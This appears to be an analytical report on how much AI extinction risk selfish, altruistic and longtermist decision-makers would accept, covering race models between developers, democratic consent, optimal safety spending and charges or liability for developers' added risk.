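A LessWrong commenter on Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) guessed how low the extinction risk would have to be before various people would activate an advanced AI. The commenter assumed that success would bring bliss throughout the reachable universe and that a long wait could make the risk very low. The guesses are rough and don't come from a model or survey.

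| Person deciding | Guessed threshold |
|---|---|
| Strong longtermist | 1 in 10 billion |
| Weak longtermist | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average person | 1% |
| Altruist with a person-affecting view | 10% |
| Selfish researcher | 30% |
| Older selfish researcher who loves fame and power | 90% |

*Beyond Existential Risk* defines strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future.

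One commenter was surprised that selfishness made so little difference. If an altruist who cares about living people (a person-affecting view) thinks a carbon tax should be $100 a ton, a selfish person should act as if it were about 10 billion times lower. But the guesses for how much AI risk that altruist and an ordinary selfish researcher would accept differ by only a factor of three. The commenter inferred that people who create AI risk bear more of it themselves than carbon emitters do, and that most of the variation in acceptable risk comes from how much someone cares about the distant future.

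The models support the small difference but suggest another reason for it. A developer suffers one of 8.2 billion deaths, and someone who burns fuel suffers a similarly tiny share of the climate damage. But the person who burns the fuel keeps most of the benefit, while the commenter's AI would benefit everyone. If an AI benefited only its developer, the private threshold in this report's first example would be six billion times the social one, a ratio close to the commenter's figure for carbon.

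The inference about the future also assumes that people can wait for a safer AI. The guessed threshold is a billion times lower for the strong longtermist than for the person-affecting altruist. The doubling example would produce the same drop with a billion future populations, which is more than the conservative estimate for Earth but far fewer than the Virgo Supercluster could hold. But if refusing the AI meant giving up longer lives forever, Jones's low-discounting result would put the longtermist's threshold at 91%, close to that of the older researcher who loves fame.

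The guesses about how much risk selfish people would accept look high if they can wait. In the earlier model, where safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the threshold was 19% for someone with 40 years left to live and 40% for someone with 15. With realistic death rates, it was about 7% for a planner who counts only people alive now, close to the commenter's 10%, and about 2% for a healthy developer in their thirties. So a young selfish researcher might be more cautious than the altruist, at least if fame isn't part of the reward.

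*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, another LessWrong post, describes a choice between an AI today with a 50% chance of causing extinction and one in 70 years with a 1% chance. A selfish 55-year-old might prefer the AI today, because they would otherwise die in 15 to 50 years, too soon to benefit from the later one. The post calls that choice abhorrent from an altruistic perspective, which it defines as counting all future generations.

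According to one reply, this is a disagreement between longtermists and everyone else, rather than between selfish people and altruists. That seems right for this example. Most people alive today would be dead in 70 years, so an altruist who counts only them would also prefer the coin flip if success brought 1,400 years of life. If the wait were 10 years instead, even the 55-year-old should usually refuse the coin flip, because they would probably live to see the safer launch.

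The reply also recommends ignoring all but one future generation, since people are bad at predicting anything more than about 20 years ahead. In the doubling example, this would raise the social threshold from 0.08% to 3.8%. But we don't need to predict much about later generations to know that extinction would prevent them from existing. Uncertainty about how long humanity would last and how good people's lives would be is a reason to give those generations somewhat less weight, but hardly a reason to ignore them.

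### Extinction and the same number of separate deaths

Even setting aside the loss of future lives, people may think extinction is worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, because it would also end every language, science and tradition, along with everything earlier people hoped others would continue. Bostrom's 2003 paper allows for this even on a person-affecting view, since extinction could make past lives worse as well as present ones.

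Jones's model leaves out this difference, but it is easy to add. If society regards extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the social threshold for present people in the doubling example halves from 7.7% to 3.8%, while the private threshold stays at 7.7%. If society regards extinction as ten times as bad, the social threshold falls to 0.77%.

There is no obvious way to measure how much worse extinction is than the same number of separate deaths. The value of a statistical life is little help, because it comes from choices in which nearly everyone else survives. Some considerations also suggest that extinction is less bad. For example, immediate extinction would avoid the grief that separate deaths cause, because no family or friends would survive.

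The calculation can count the same loss twice. Someone who says that extinction is 100 times as bad as separate deaths may already be including the generations who would never live. Adding 100 future populations as well would then make the threshold much too low.

### Risk without permission

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers for permission to jump over an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks an AI company has an even greater duty not to release a potentially catastrophic model. The gains could be much larger than five minutes saved, but the company would risk eight billion lives without knowing the probability of disaster or asking most of the people concerned.

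Häggström calculates that a release with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would kill 8,000 people on average. He considers this a lot of deaths for a single product. But philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and he is reluctant to base an absolute prohibition on such a calculation alone. Including 10^16 future people would raise the expected deaths to 10 billion. He has some sympathy for counting them, but now sees this as an impractical detour when AI may threaten people who are already alive.

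The 8,000 deaths also don't necessarily rule out a release under the small-risk formula. At $14.2 million per death, a one-in-a-million risk costs about $116 billion. A widely used AI model could be worth more than that to the people now alive, in which case its release would be justified under the formula, whether or not anyone agreed to the risk.

Søren Elverlin made a more absolute objection in the comments on *Quick polls on AGI doom*. He argued that choosing an acceptable probability of doom means choosing how many people one is willing to kill in expectation, and that answers of a million or a billion would both be monstrous. On this view, nobody may decide alone to take such a gamble, whatever they hope to gain.

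The poll's author replied that a threshold of 0.01% already implies about a million expected deaths, and asked how Elverlin would weigh the lives that AI could save by reducing poverty or preventing an engineered pandemic. The author also asked whether the real problem was that one person would be deciding for everyone, and whether a 33% risk would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it. A vote can't make the gamble acceptable if the expected deaths are what make it wrong. But if the problem is unilateral action, even a high risk might become acceptable with the right kind of agreement.

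### Many releases

Häggström also warns against applying a personal threshold to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction and these risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release could have only about a 0.06% chance of causing extinction.

The risks might not be independent. For example, if all the models relied on the same safety method, a run of harmless releases would be some evidence that the method works, and the total risk would be lower than calculated here. But later models would probably be more capable, so we might learn little about their safety from earlier ones.

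Someone can avoid this mistake by comparing the risk of each release with the gain from that release alone, instead of counting the total gain again each time. Suppose 35 releases together double everyone's consumption, and each raises utility by an equal part of the increase from 6 to 6.5. The threshold for each release is then only about 0.2%, counting present people. If every release were exactly at its threshold, the total risk would be 7.7%, the same as the threshold for a single project that provided the whole gain.

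### Who gets a vote

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. If AI developers likewise needed everyone's consent before endangering humanity, each person would have a veto, which would amount to a ban, as Häggström concedes in his criticism of Bostrom. The same rule would have stopped much of the technology that has made societies rich. Without a veto, some people would face the risk without consenting to it, and Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that we should not call this informed consent.

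He therefore argues for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks neither condition holds now. He also wants voters to consent to the changes that successful AI would bring, since it could disrupt every part of the labour market even if nobody died.

The highest extinction risk that society would accept can vary greatly depending on whether it decides by individual veto, by majority vote or by adding up everyone's gains and losses. The earlier example of a treatment that extends life to 1,400 years shows this, using the now-or-never model with a 3% discount rate and assuming that everyone votes selfishly. If 60% of people get the treatment, each of them would accept a 44% risk, so a majority would approve a risk that high. Adding up everyone's gains and losses gives a threshold of 32%, and if individuals had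 a veto, anyone who didn't get the treatment would block any risk. If only 10% of people get the treatment, adding up gains and losses gives a threshold of 7%, but a majority would reject any risk.

Majority approval is a poor substitute for counting everyone's losses. It can permit too much risk when most people benefit, and too little when a minority benefits a great deal. Compensation could bring the results of the two methods closer, for instance if the people who received the treatment paid for everyone else to have it.

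None of these procedures gives unborn people a vote. Someone with a person-affecting view may see no problem with this, since people who never exist because of an extinction have no interests to ignore. Ordinary policy analysis also usually focuses on people now alive. For example, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of roughly $10 million that US policymakers place on each existing life.

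A longtermist would reply that institutions should protect future people because those people cannot vote. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* recommends that AI policy institutions take account of future generations, because gambling with our own lives may make selfish sense to some of us. In the doubling example, every living person could rationally vote for a 5% risk of extinction, since each would selfishly accept up to 7.7%. Together they would approve about 65 times the risk that is optimal when the 100 future populations are included. Real voters may care about their grandchildren and choose a lower risk, but few are likely to give someone born in 5,000 years the same weight as themselves.

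## How rivals raise the risk a developer will accept

A vote against launching binds only the developers who have to obey it, so a developer who holds back is still in danger if a rival launches. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seems to be falling behind.

### The threshold when a rival would launch anyway

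Some notation:

- p is the probability that the developer's own launch causes extinction.
- q is the probability that the rival's launch causes extinction.
- UW is the developer's utility if they launch first and succeed.
- UL is the developer's utility if the rival launches first and succeeds.

Suppose that only the first launch matters, because whoever succeeds can prevent later systems from doing harm. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p) × UW to the developer and holding back is worth (1 − q) × UL, so the threshold is

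p* = 1 − (1 − q) × UL/UW.

With no rival, the developer on average US consumption who has a γ of 2 and would gain a 100-fold increase accepts a risk of up to 14.2%. If a rival would otherwise launch at a 20% risk and leave them no better off, holding back is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and the threshold rises to 1 − 4.8/6.99, or 31%. The threshold is 26% if losing the race would still double their consumption, and 20%, the same as the rival's own risk, if winner and loser fare equally well.

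| Developer's consumption if the rival wins | Rival's risk 0% | Rival's risk 10% | Rival's risk 20% | Rival's risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 28% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| Stays the same | 14% | 23% | 31% | 57% |
| Doubles | 7% | 16% | 26% | 54% |
| Rises 100-fold | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the developer launches only if their system is safer than the rival's. In the rows above, they would also launch a system more dangerous than the rival's to win, and they accept more extra danger the worse they expect to fare if they lose.

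A rival can also make the developer more cautious. If the rival's system is perfectly safe and would double the developer's consumption, the developer accepts a risk of at most 7% instead of 14.2%, because it gets about half of the utility gain by doing nothing. In that row, such a rival raises the threshold only if the rival's risk is above 7.7%, which is the most the developer would accept to double its consumption.

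A rival changes the social threshold too. If the public's consumption doubles whoever wins, the public wants the safer launch, so it would want the developer to go ahead at any risk below the rival's 20%. This is true even if we count future people, since they face the rival's risk in any case. A planner who could stop both developers would return to the earlier social threshold, which was 0.08% in the doubling example with 100 future populations.

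People often defend a risky project by saying that someone else will do it anyway. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, describes an extreme case in which many people decide independently whether to use dangerous AI systems, and each expects the others to use them enough to destroy humanity eventually. Each then has a reason to use them too, including people who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone. In the formula, q is then 100%, holding back is worth nothing, and the developer accepts any risk short of certain death.

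The argument is weaker if the rival might not launch. With a 50% chance that it doesn't, the 31% threshold falls to 23%. The argument also assumes that the developer's launch would replace the rival's. If both systems will run and either could independently kill everyone, the rival's risk reduces the value of launching and of not launching in the same proportion. The threshold is then 14.2% however dangerous the rival's system is, assuming the developer gains nothing if it loses the race.

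Two developers who reason this way can also push each other to accept more risk. Suppose cutting safety lets a developer finish sooner and the loser gains nothing. If the rival plans to launch at a 20% risk, the developer would accept up to 31% to be first. The rival would then accept up to 41% to regain the lead, and the developer up to 49%. The formula sets no limit below 100%, although in practice each further cut in safety probably saves less time.

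### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter either side

If both developers would launch at the same risk (p equals q), each should launch as long as winning is better than losing, whether that risk is 1% or 90%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan builds a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) around this point. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

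Two players, such as the United States and China, compete for a prize V, whose value changes randomly over time. As in the first section, I is the leader's investment, π is the probability that a launch goes well, and D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player. Time spent on safety research raises π, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the winner takes everything, the two expect, at the moment of launch:

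leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. (The random movement of V plays no part in this result, as Tan acknowledges, because the players only compare payoffs at the moment of launch.)

With the figures from the first section (an investment of 10, a catastrophe cost of 90 and a 90% chance of success), leading beats following once the prize is above about 11, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is above about 21. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the prize is 15, for example, the leader expects to lose 5.5 and the follower expects to lose 9, so each would rather lead.

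If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the leader expects to lose 86.5 and the follower 90, so leading is still better by 3.5. The worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay the launch, but it greatly widens the suicide region, the range of prizes for which both players race at an expected loss. That region now runs from 11 to 111. A planner who counts both players' losses would wait for a prize of 31 in the original case and 211 in the worse one.

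This is nearly the opposite of what Shah expected. Tan compares the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue, so it has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive. In the AGI race, a country that doesn't launch is still exposed to its rival's launch.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D. That seems too strong, because a disaster might also convince them that a launch is less likely to go well, and π does not cancel. If they lowered their estimate of π from 90% to 50%, the prize needed to make leading better than following would rise from 11 to 20.

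The cancellation is exact only if the risk is the same whoever launches. Suppose the rival would take more care and have a 95% chance of success. The follower then expects to lose only 4.5, and a player with a 90% chance of success should launch only if the prize is above 16. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the prize would have to be above 61, so a worse catastrophe now makes the less careful player less willing to launch.

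The opposite happens if a player believes that its rival is less careful. If it gives itself a 90% chance of success and the rival 80%, it should launch for any prize above about 1, and a worse catastrophe strengthens its reason to launch. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each player can believe that it is the safer one, even though this is true of at most one of them.

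The assumption that the second mover gets nothing is also doubtful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line. Companies would then compete for years to stay ahead, and second place would be worth a good deal. If the follower got a share of the prize, the catastrophe term would still cancel, but players would need a larger prize before they raced.

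With more than two players, the term still cancels between any pair of them. The planner's side of the comparison changes much more, because Tan's planner counts only the two players' losses, while a real catastrophe would also kill about 8.2 billion people who are not in the race. Unless those people share in the prize, the gap between 21 and 31 greatly understates how far the leader is from the social optimum.

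The most important assumption is that the rival will launch if the player doesn't. In the original example, if both players stayed out, each would get zero, which is better than losing 5.5 or 9. Throughout the suicide region, a player wants to launch only because it expects the other to launch.

### When both sides would rather stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a choice that two countries make before the race begins. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that develops it first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from the added danger.

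When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from a half to 1 − x. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate.

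But if the rival is accelerating, both countries incur c either way, and joining the race is worth an extra 16 whether c is 10 or 10,000. Tan's cancellation therefore also occurs in the RAND model when the rival races. The two models differ because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens if the rival holds back. When c is large, their game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

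Their conclusion assumes that the added danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they suggest relaxing this assumption. If a second accelerating country raised the expected loss by a further 20 in the example, that country would do better not to accelerate even after its rival had started, and mutual acceleration would no longer be stable.

They also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. With c at 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of that is 10% per round, a country that has to commit to one pace keeps to the baseline as long as it earns at least 0.67 more than accelerating in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, the baseline has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could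 therefore break down as it gets closer.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post, calculates that a mutual pause becomes stable once the risk of extinction reaches the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from extinction. This threshold is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

For a self-interested developer, this is the ordinary private threshold. The developer in our example would gain 0.99 units by winning and lose 6 by dying, so their threshold is 0.99/6.99, or 14.2%. Two such developers would break a pause if the risk was below 14.2% and, if each trusted the other, keep to it if the risk was above that. A commenter on the post noted that rapid progress might also save a decision-maker from dying of old age. In the now-or-never model with a 3% discount rate, someone with 40 years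 left has a threshold of 44% for longer life alone, because their remaining years are worth 56% as much as the longer life. Adding the 100-fold gain in consumption raises the threshold to 1 − 0.56 × 6/6.99, or 52%, so a pause between two such developers would be stable only above that level of risk.

Whether a developer is better off pausing depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Suppose that the extinction risk is 20% whichever developer launches, that each has an even chance of winning if both race, and that losing leaves a developer's consumption unchanged. Pausing is then the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least 49% likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 32% if losing would double the developer's consumption, and rises to 66% if losing would halve it.

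Some developers say they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes remarks from Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In this model, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop. The danger ends only when both have stopped, and each then keeps earning profits from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they always stop eventually, because a firm that stops at a sufficiently dangerous point knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too. However, they stop where it suits them, and the model doesn't count anyone else's losses.

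If a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing, because the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one of the model's numerical cases, this happens if noticing takes more than 15 years on average (taking the model's unit of time as a year). Distrust is a bigger problem. When noticing takes two years on average, the model's formulas imply that the firms race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival would ever stop. Between about 9% and 17%, they might either stop or race. These percentages are so low partly because disaster in this case arrives after only a year of racing on average, which makes racing nearly worthless. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need more trust to stop.

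Faster detection doesn't always help. A firm that stops first loses less, because its rival responds sooner, but so does a firm that keeps racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. At some levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring removes the outcome in which both firms stop together, and only a larger improvement makes a firm willing to stop first.

### The number of rivals, their hostility and what they know

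So far each developer has chosen only whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's own s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

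If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε/n to the probability that the team wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both increase it. It falls when capability matters more (a higher μ), because cutting safety then does less to help a team win.

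The next table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1, the value at which dropping all safety precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
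| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are known, the leading team cuts safety only if the second team is close behind, which happens often when teams are similar. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. In that case, adding teams can lower the risk, an exception to the rule that more teams raise it. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

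The column for teams that know only their own capability is somewhat suspect. With two teams, the formula still gives a 33% risk as enmity approaches zero, although teams that hardly care who wins have little reason to cut safety. The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also qualifies the general claim about information. It finds that revealing capabilities can reduce the danger when rivals learn they are far apart, and increase it when they learn they are close.

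Enmity in this model measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, relative to dying, so it doesn't require hatred. The developer with a γ of 2 has 6.99 units after winning and 6 after losing, so their enmity is only 0.14. If two such developers knew each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster would be about 13%, and with no knowledge of capabilities it would be zero.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, applies Jones's figures to a similar race between two teams. With log utility, a planner would use AI for 40 years at a total extinction risk of 33%, as in Jones's model. If the losing team gets 70% of the winner's consumption and the leader has a head start worth 1.8 years of AI use, the leader has to continue until the other team is so rich that 43% more consumption isn't worth a further 1.8% risk of death. This takes the equivalent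 of 139 years of AI use, with a 75% risk of extinction.

The result is very sensitive to how the winner treats the loser. By Currie's formulas, the risk falls from 75% to 48% if the loser gets 80% of the winner's consumption, and the race adds no risk if the loser gets 84% or more. A head start of 3.6 years would have the same effect with the loser's share at 70%. The result also depends on the curvature, γ. With a γ of 2, the race raises the total risk from 4% to 12%, which is still almost three times what the planner would choose.

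### Whether a more careful entrant helps

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Once there are enough firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. The model also gives some support to developers who accept that racing is dangerous but argue that they should take part because they are more careful than the others. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can reduce the danger in some cases, both by winning and by leading private firms to be more careful. A firm that can credibly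 commit to going slowly can have a similar effect on its competitors.

Suppose one developer would certainly launch at a 20% risk, and an entrant with a 10% risk has an even chance of launching first. Entry lowers the total risk to 15%. But entry makes things worse if the competition leads both developers to cut safety and adds more than 5 percentage points to each one's risk, or if the entrant's true risk is above 20%, which the entrant may not realise.

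*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a further problem, which is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the first developer had only a 50% chance of ever launching, the total risk without the entrant was 10%. If the entrant's arrival makes it certain that one of them will launch, the total rises to 15%, even though the entrant is twice as safe as the first developer.

A self-interested developer would enter the race in many cases where doing so doesn't reduce the risk. If they gain nothing from losing and the rival will launch at a 20% risk, they want to launch first at any risk up to 31%. Below 20%, their launch makes everyone safer. Between 20% and 31%, it makes everyone less safe, including themselves, but they still prefer it because of the prize for winning. In both cases, they would have the same reason to tell the public that they were the more careful developer.

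## Safety spending and the charge that would close the gap

A developer who has decided to launch, whether or not it has a rival, can still pay for more safety work first. One more round of tests might lower the extinction risk by only a tiny amount, so using the VSL here avoids the problems it has with large gambles. A person with the average US VSL of $14.2 million would pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If all 8.2 billion people had that VSL, together they would pay about $116 billion.

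The second amount is 8.2 billion times the first. The gap between launch thresholds was usually much smaller, because a developer who ignored other people's deaths also ignored their gains. The developer pays for safety spending, but nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, so nothing offsets the deaths the developer ignores.

The gap is somewhat smaller if the developer pays only part of the safety costs. A founder who owns 10% of a company bears a tenth of its costs, so they would approve company spending of up to $142 to remove the one-in-a-million risk. A safety programme that costs the company $100 million is worthwhile for society if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 1 in 1.2 billion. The founder's share is $10 million, so the programme is worthwhile for them only if it lowers the risk by more than about 70 percentage points.

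A richer developer would pay more to stay alive. The table uses VSLs from earlier sections and assumes that the developer pays the full cost.

| Developer | VSL | Pays to remove a one-in-a-million risk | Society would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | $14.2 million | $14.20 | 8.2 billion times as much |
| 100 times the average income, income elasticity of 1 | $1.42 billion | $1,420 | 82 million times as much |
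| Consumes $4 million a year, γ of 2 | $112 billion | $112,000 | 1 million times as much |

Even with the implausibly high VSL in the last row, the gap is a factor of a million. Using the income-adjusted world average VSL of $4.5 million for everyone else would lower society's payment to $37 billion and narrow each gap by a factor of about three.

The gap is much smaller when the safety measure is a delay, because the public then bears most of the cost. Take the founder from the first example, who receives 1 in 10 million of the project's value. If a delay costs the world $100 billion, it costs this founder $10,000. Society should accept the delay if it lowers the risk by at least about 1 in 1.2 million, while the founder should accept it only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.07%. The founder's threshold is 820 times society's, the same ratio as for the launch. A selfish developer therefore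 neglects safety work they pay for themselves much more than safety work paid for mainly by the public through delay.

### What citizens would pay together

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and to which the United States responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think that the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be reasonable, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid. He also argues more directly that if the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

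His model has one representative person, who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk then strikes once, at the end of ten years. In the baseline:

- The extinction risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population the size of the present one.

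He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. When he ignored future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages seem too high for the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. This happens because the formula compares the value of a person's remaining life with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten. If we count all ten years, the best amount in the baseline is zero, since even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.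 The same correction would increase the share of simulations in which people should spend nothing.

Whether current spending is high enough depends on how much risk the first few billion dollars would remove, and Jones's baseline is pessimistic about that. By his formula, $400 billion of US spending would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points.

In the January 2025 draft of the paper, Jones concluded that even a selfish perspective implies that we should be spending significant amounts on safety. In the March version, Jones wrote more cautiously that it suggests we might. "Selfish" here describes a generation that ignores later ones. The representative person chooses how much to spend assuming that everyone else will spend the same, and the risk depends on the total. One American paying alone would get the same reduction in risk per dollar, but would count only their own life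 instead of about 340 million. Even if a dollar bought $100 worth of safety for the country, that safety would be worth far less than a cent to the person who paid. The selfish argument therefore supports citizens taxing themselves, but it gives a self-interested developer no reason to pay.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case with methods that US agencies already use. They start from published estimates that put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Combining these, they calculate that each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

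Their proposed package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. With a low value of a statistical life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7%), those lives are worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

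The package would cost each American about $1,200 and, even on the cautious assumptions, would be worth about $2,000 to each. But one person funding it alone would pay $400 billion for the same $2,000 benefit.

The 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. Most of the money is for preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so we can't infer much about AI alone from the total. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

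A country that counts only its own citizens also underspends on safety, but by much less than a developer does, since Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population. On the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Counting future people would justify far more spending. With 100 future populations of today's size, removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth about $12 trillion instead of $116 billion. The two philosophers argue that democratic governments can't spend that much, because voters would not accept the taxes and cuts to programmes like Social Security. They advise people who care about the distant future to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk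 by almost as much as the higher spending would.

### A charge for the added risk

Governments could spend the money themselves or make developers pay for the risk they create. Jones notes at the end of his paper that AI labs' actions have huge externalities, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

We can work out how large a charge would make a selfish developer choose as society would. The developer already counts the added risk to their own life, so the charge has to cover everyone else's:

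charge = added extinction risk × total VSL of all other people.

For a one-in-a-million risk, the charge is $116 billion, and subtracting the developer's own $14.20 makes no visible difference. A safety programme that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save the developer about $116 million in charges, so they would willingly spend $100 million on it.

*Extinction Bounties*, an online proposal, uses nearly the same formula with a VSL of $10 million, which gives $82 billion. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's rule that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the probability of detection. If regulators caught half of the risky launches, they would have to double the fine.

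The charge corrects the developer's choice of how safe to make the system, but by itself it can make the developer too reluctant to launch. The founder in the $10 trillion example gains only $1 million, so with the full charge they would accept a risk of about 1 in 116 billion. The social threshold is ten million times higher, at 1 in 11,600. Society would also have to pay the founder for everyone else's gains to raise the founder's threshold to that level.

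Leaving out those gains can make a project look worse for the world than it is. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He calls this bet good for the company but bad for the world. That is true if the $100 billion is the whole benefit, because the expected gain is then $50 billion and the expected loss is $116 billion. But if the company captures only 2.2% of the value it creates, as Nordhaus estimated for past innovations, the world's expected gain is about $2.3 trillion. Even then, the company has far too little reason to reduce the risk before it launches.

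### Collecting before the catastrophe

Normally a company pays for harm after causing it, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. The threat of liability can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It also fails for smaller disasters. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond the point of bankruptcy, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

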